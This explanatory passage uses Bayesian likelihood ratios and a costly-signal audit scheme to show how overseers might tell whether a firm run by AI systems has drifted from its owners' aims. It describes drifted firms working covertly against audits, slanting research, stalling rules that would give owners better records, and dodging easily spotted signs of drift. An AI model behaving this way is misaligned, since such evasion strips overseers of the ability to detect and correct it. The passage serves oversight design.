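Heavy engagement barely changes the overseers' estimate, while covert work against audits makes drift about seven times as likely as before. The general rule is:

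odds of drift after seeing a sign = odds before × (share of drifted firms with the sign / share of sound firms with it)

The ratio in brackets is 1.33 for heavy engagement and 10 for the covert work. If the initial probability of drift is 5 percent, the ratio would have to be 19 to make drift as likely as not. So on these figures, even a firm that works secretly against its audits is probably sound. The covert work justifies a thorough investigation, but not closing the firm.

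A sign's rarity among sound firms matters more than how common it is among drifted ones. Even if every drifted firm engaged heavily, seeing a firm do so would raise the chance that it had drifted to only 8 percent, because so many sound firms do it too. If only 1 percent of sound firms worked covertly against their audits, catching a firm doing so would raise that chance to 68 percent.

Finding no sign of covert work is reassuring only if the overseers are good at finding such signs. On the original figures, a firm with no sign of covert work has a 3.2 percent chance of having drifted. If the overseers had a quarter of the investigators and found a quarter as many cases of both kinds, the chance would be 4.6 percent, only slightly lower than their starting estimate.

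The overseers should therefore look for behaviour that makes sense for a drifted firm but not for one that serves its owners. Slanted research is a weak sign of drift, because people who run companies for profit slant research too. If the agency found 20 errors in the manufacturer's studies and 17 favoured the firm, it could be fairly sure that the errors weren't random, since 20 tosses of a fair coin would give 17 or more heads less than once in 700 tries. It should then trust the studies less, but it would have learned little about whether the firm had drifted. Secret payments to charities are also a good reason to distrust the charities' comments but a weak sign of drift, because they can serve the owners well.

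It would be more telling if the manufacturer gave the committee one account of an amendment and its owners another, or if its lobbying cost the owners money and did nothing but reduce supervision of the AI systems. The overseers could also propose two equally technical rules, one that made products cheaper to test and one that gave the owners better records of what the systems were doing. A sound firm should help with both if its owners want them. If the manufacturer answered questions about the first within minutes but kept finding reasons to delay the second, the overseers would learn something they couldn't learn from the quality of its work.

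A drifted firm that knows what its overseers are looking for will avoid any sign of drift that is easy to avoid. The best test is therefore one that a drifted firm would lose more by passing than by failing, as with a costly signal. Suppose the agency offers faster approvals, worth 50, to firms that accept unannounced audits by experts the agency chooses. A sound firm would lose 10 in time spent on the audits, so it accepts. A drifted firm would lose 200, because the auditors would stop it from pursuing its aims, so it refuses. But this works only if the auditors can recognize drift. If they can't, a drifted firm would also lose only 10, so it will accept the audits and get its products approved faster.
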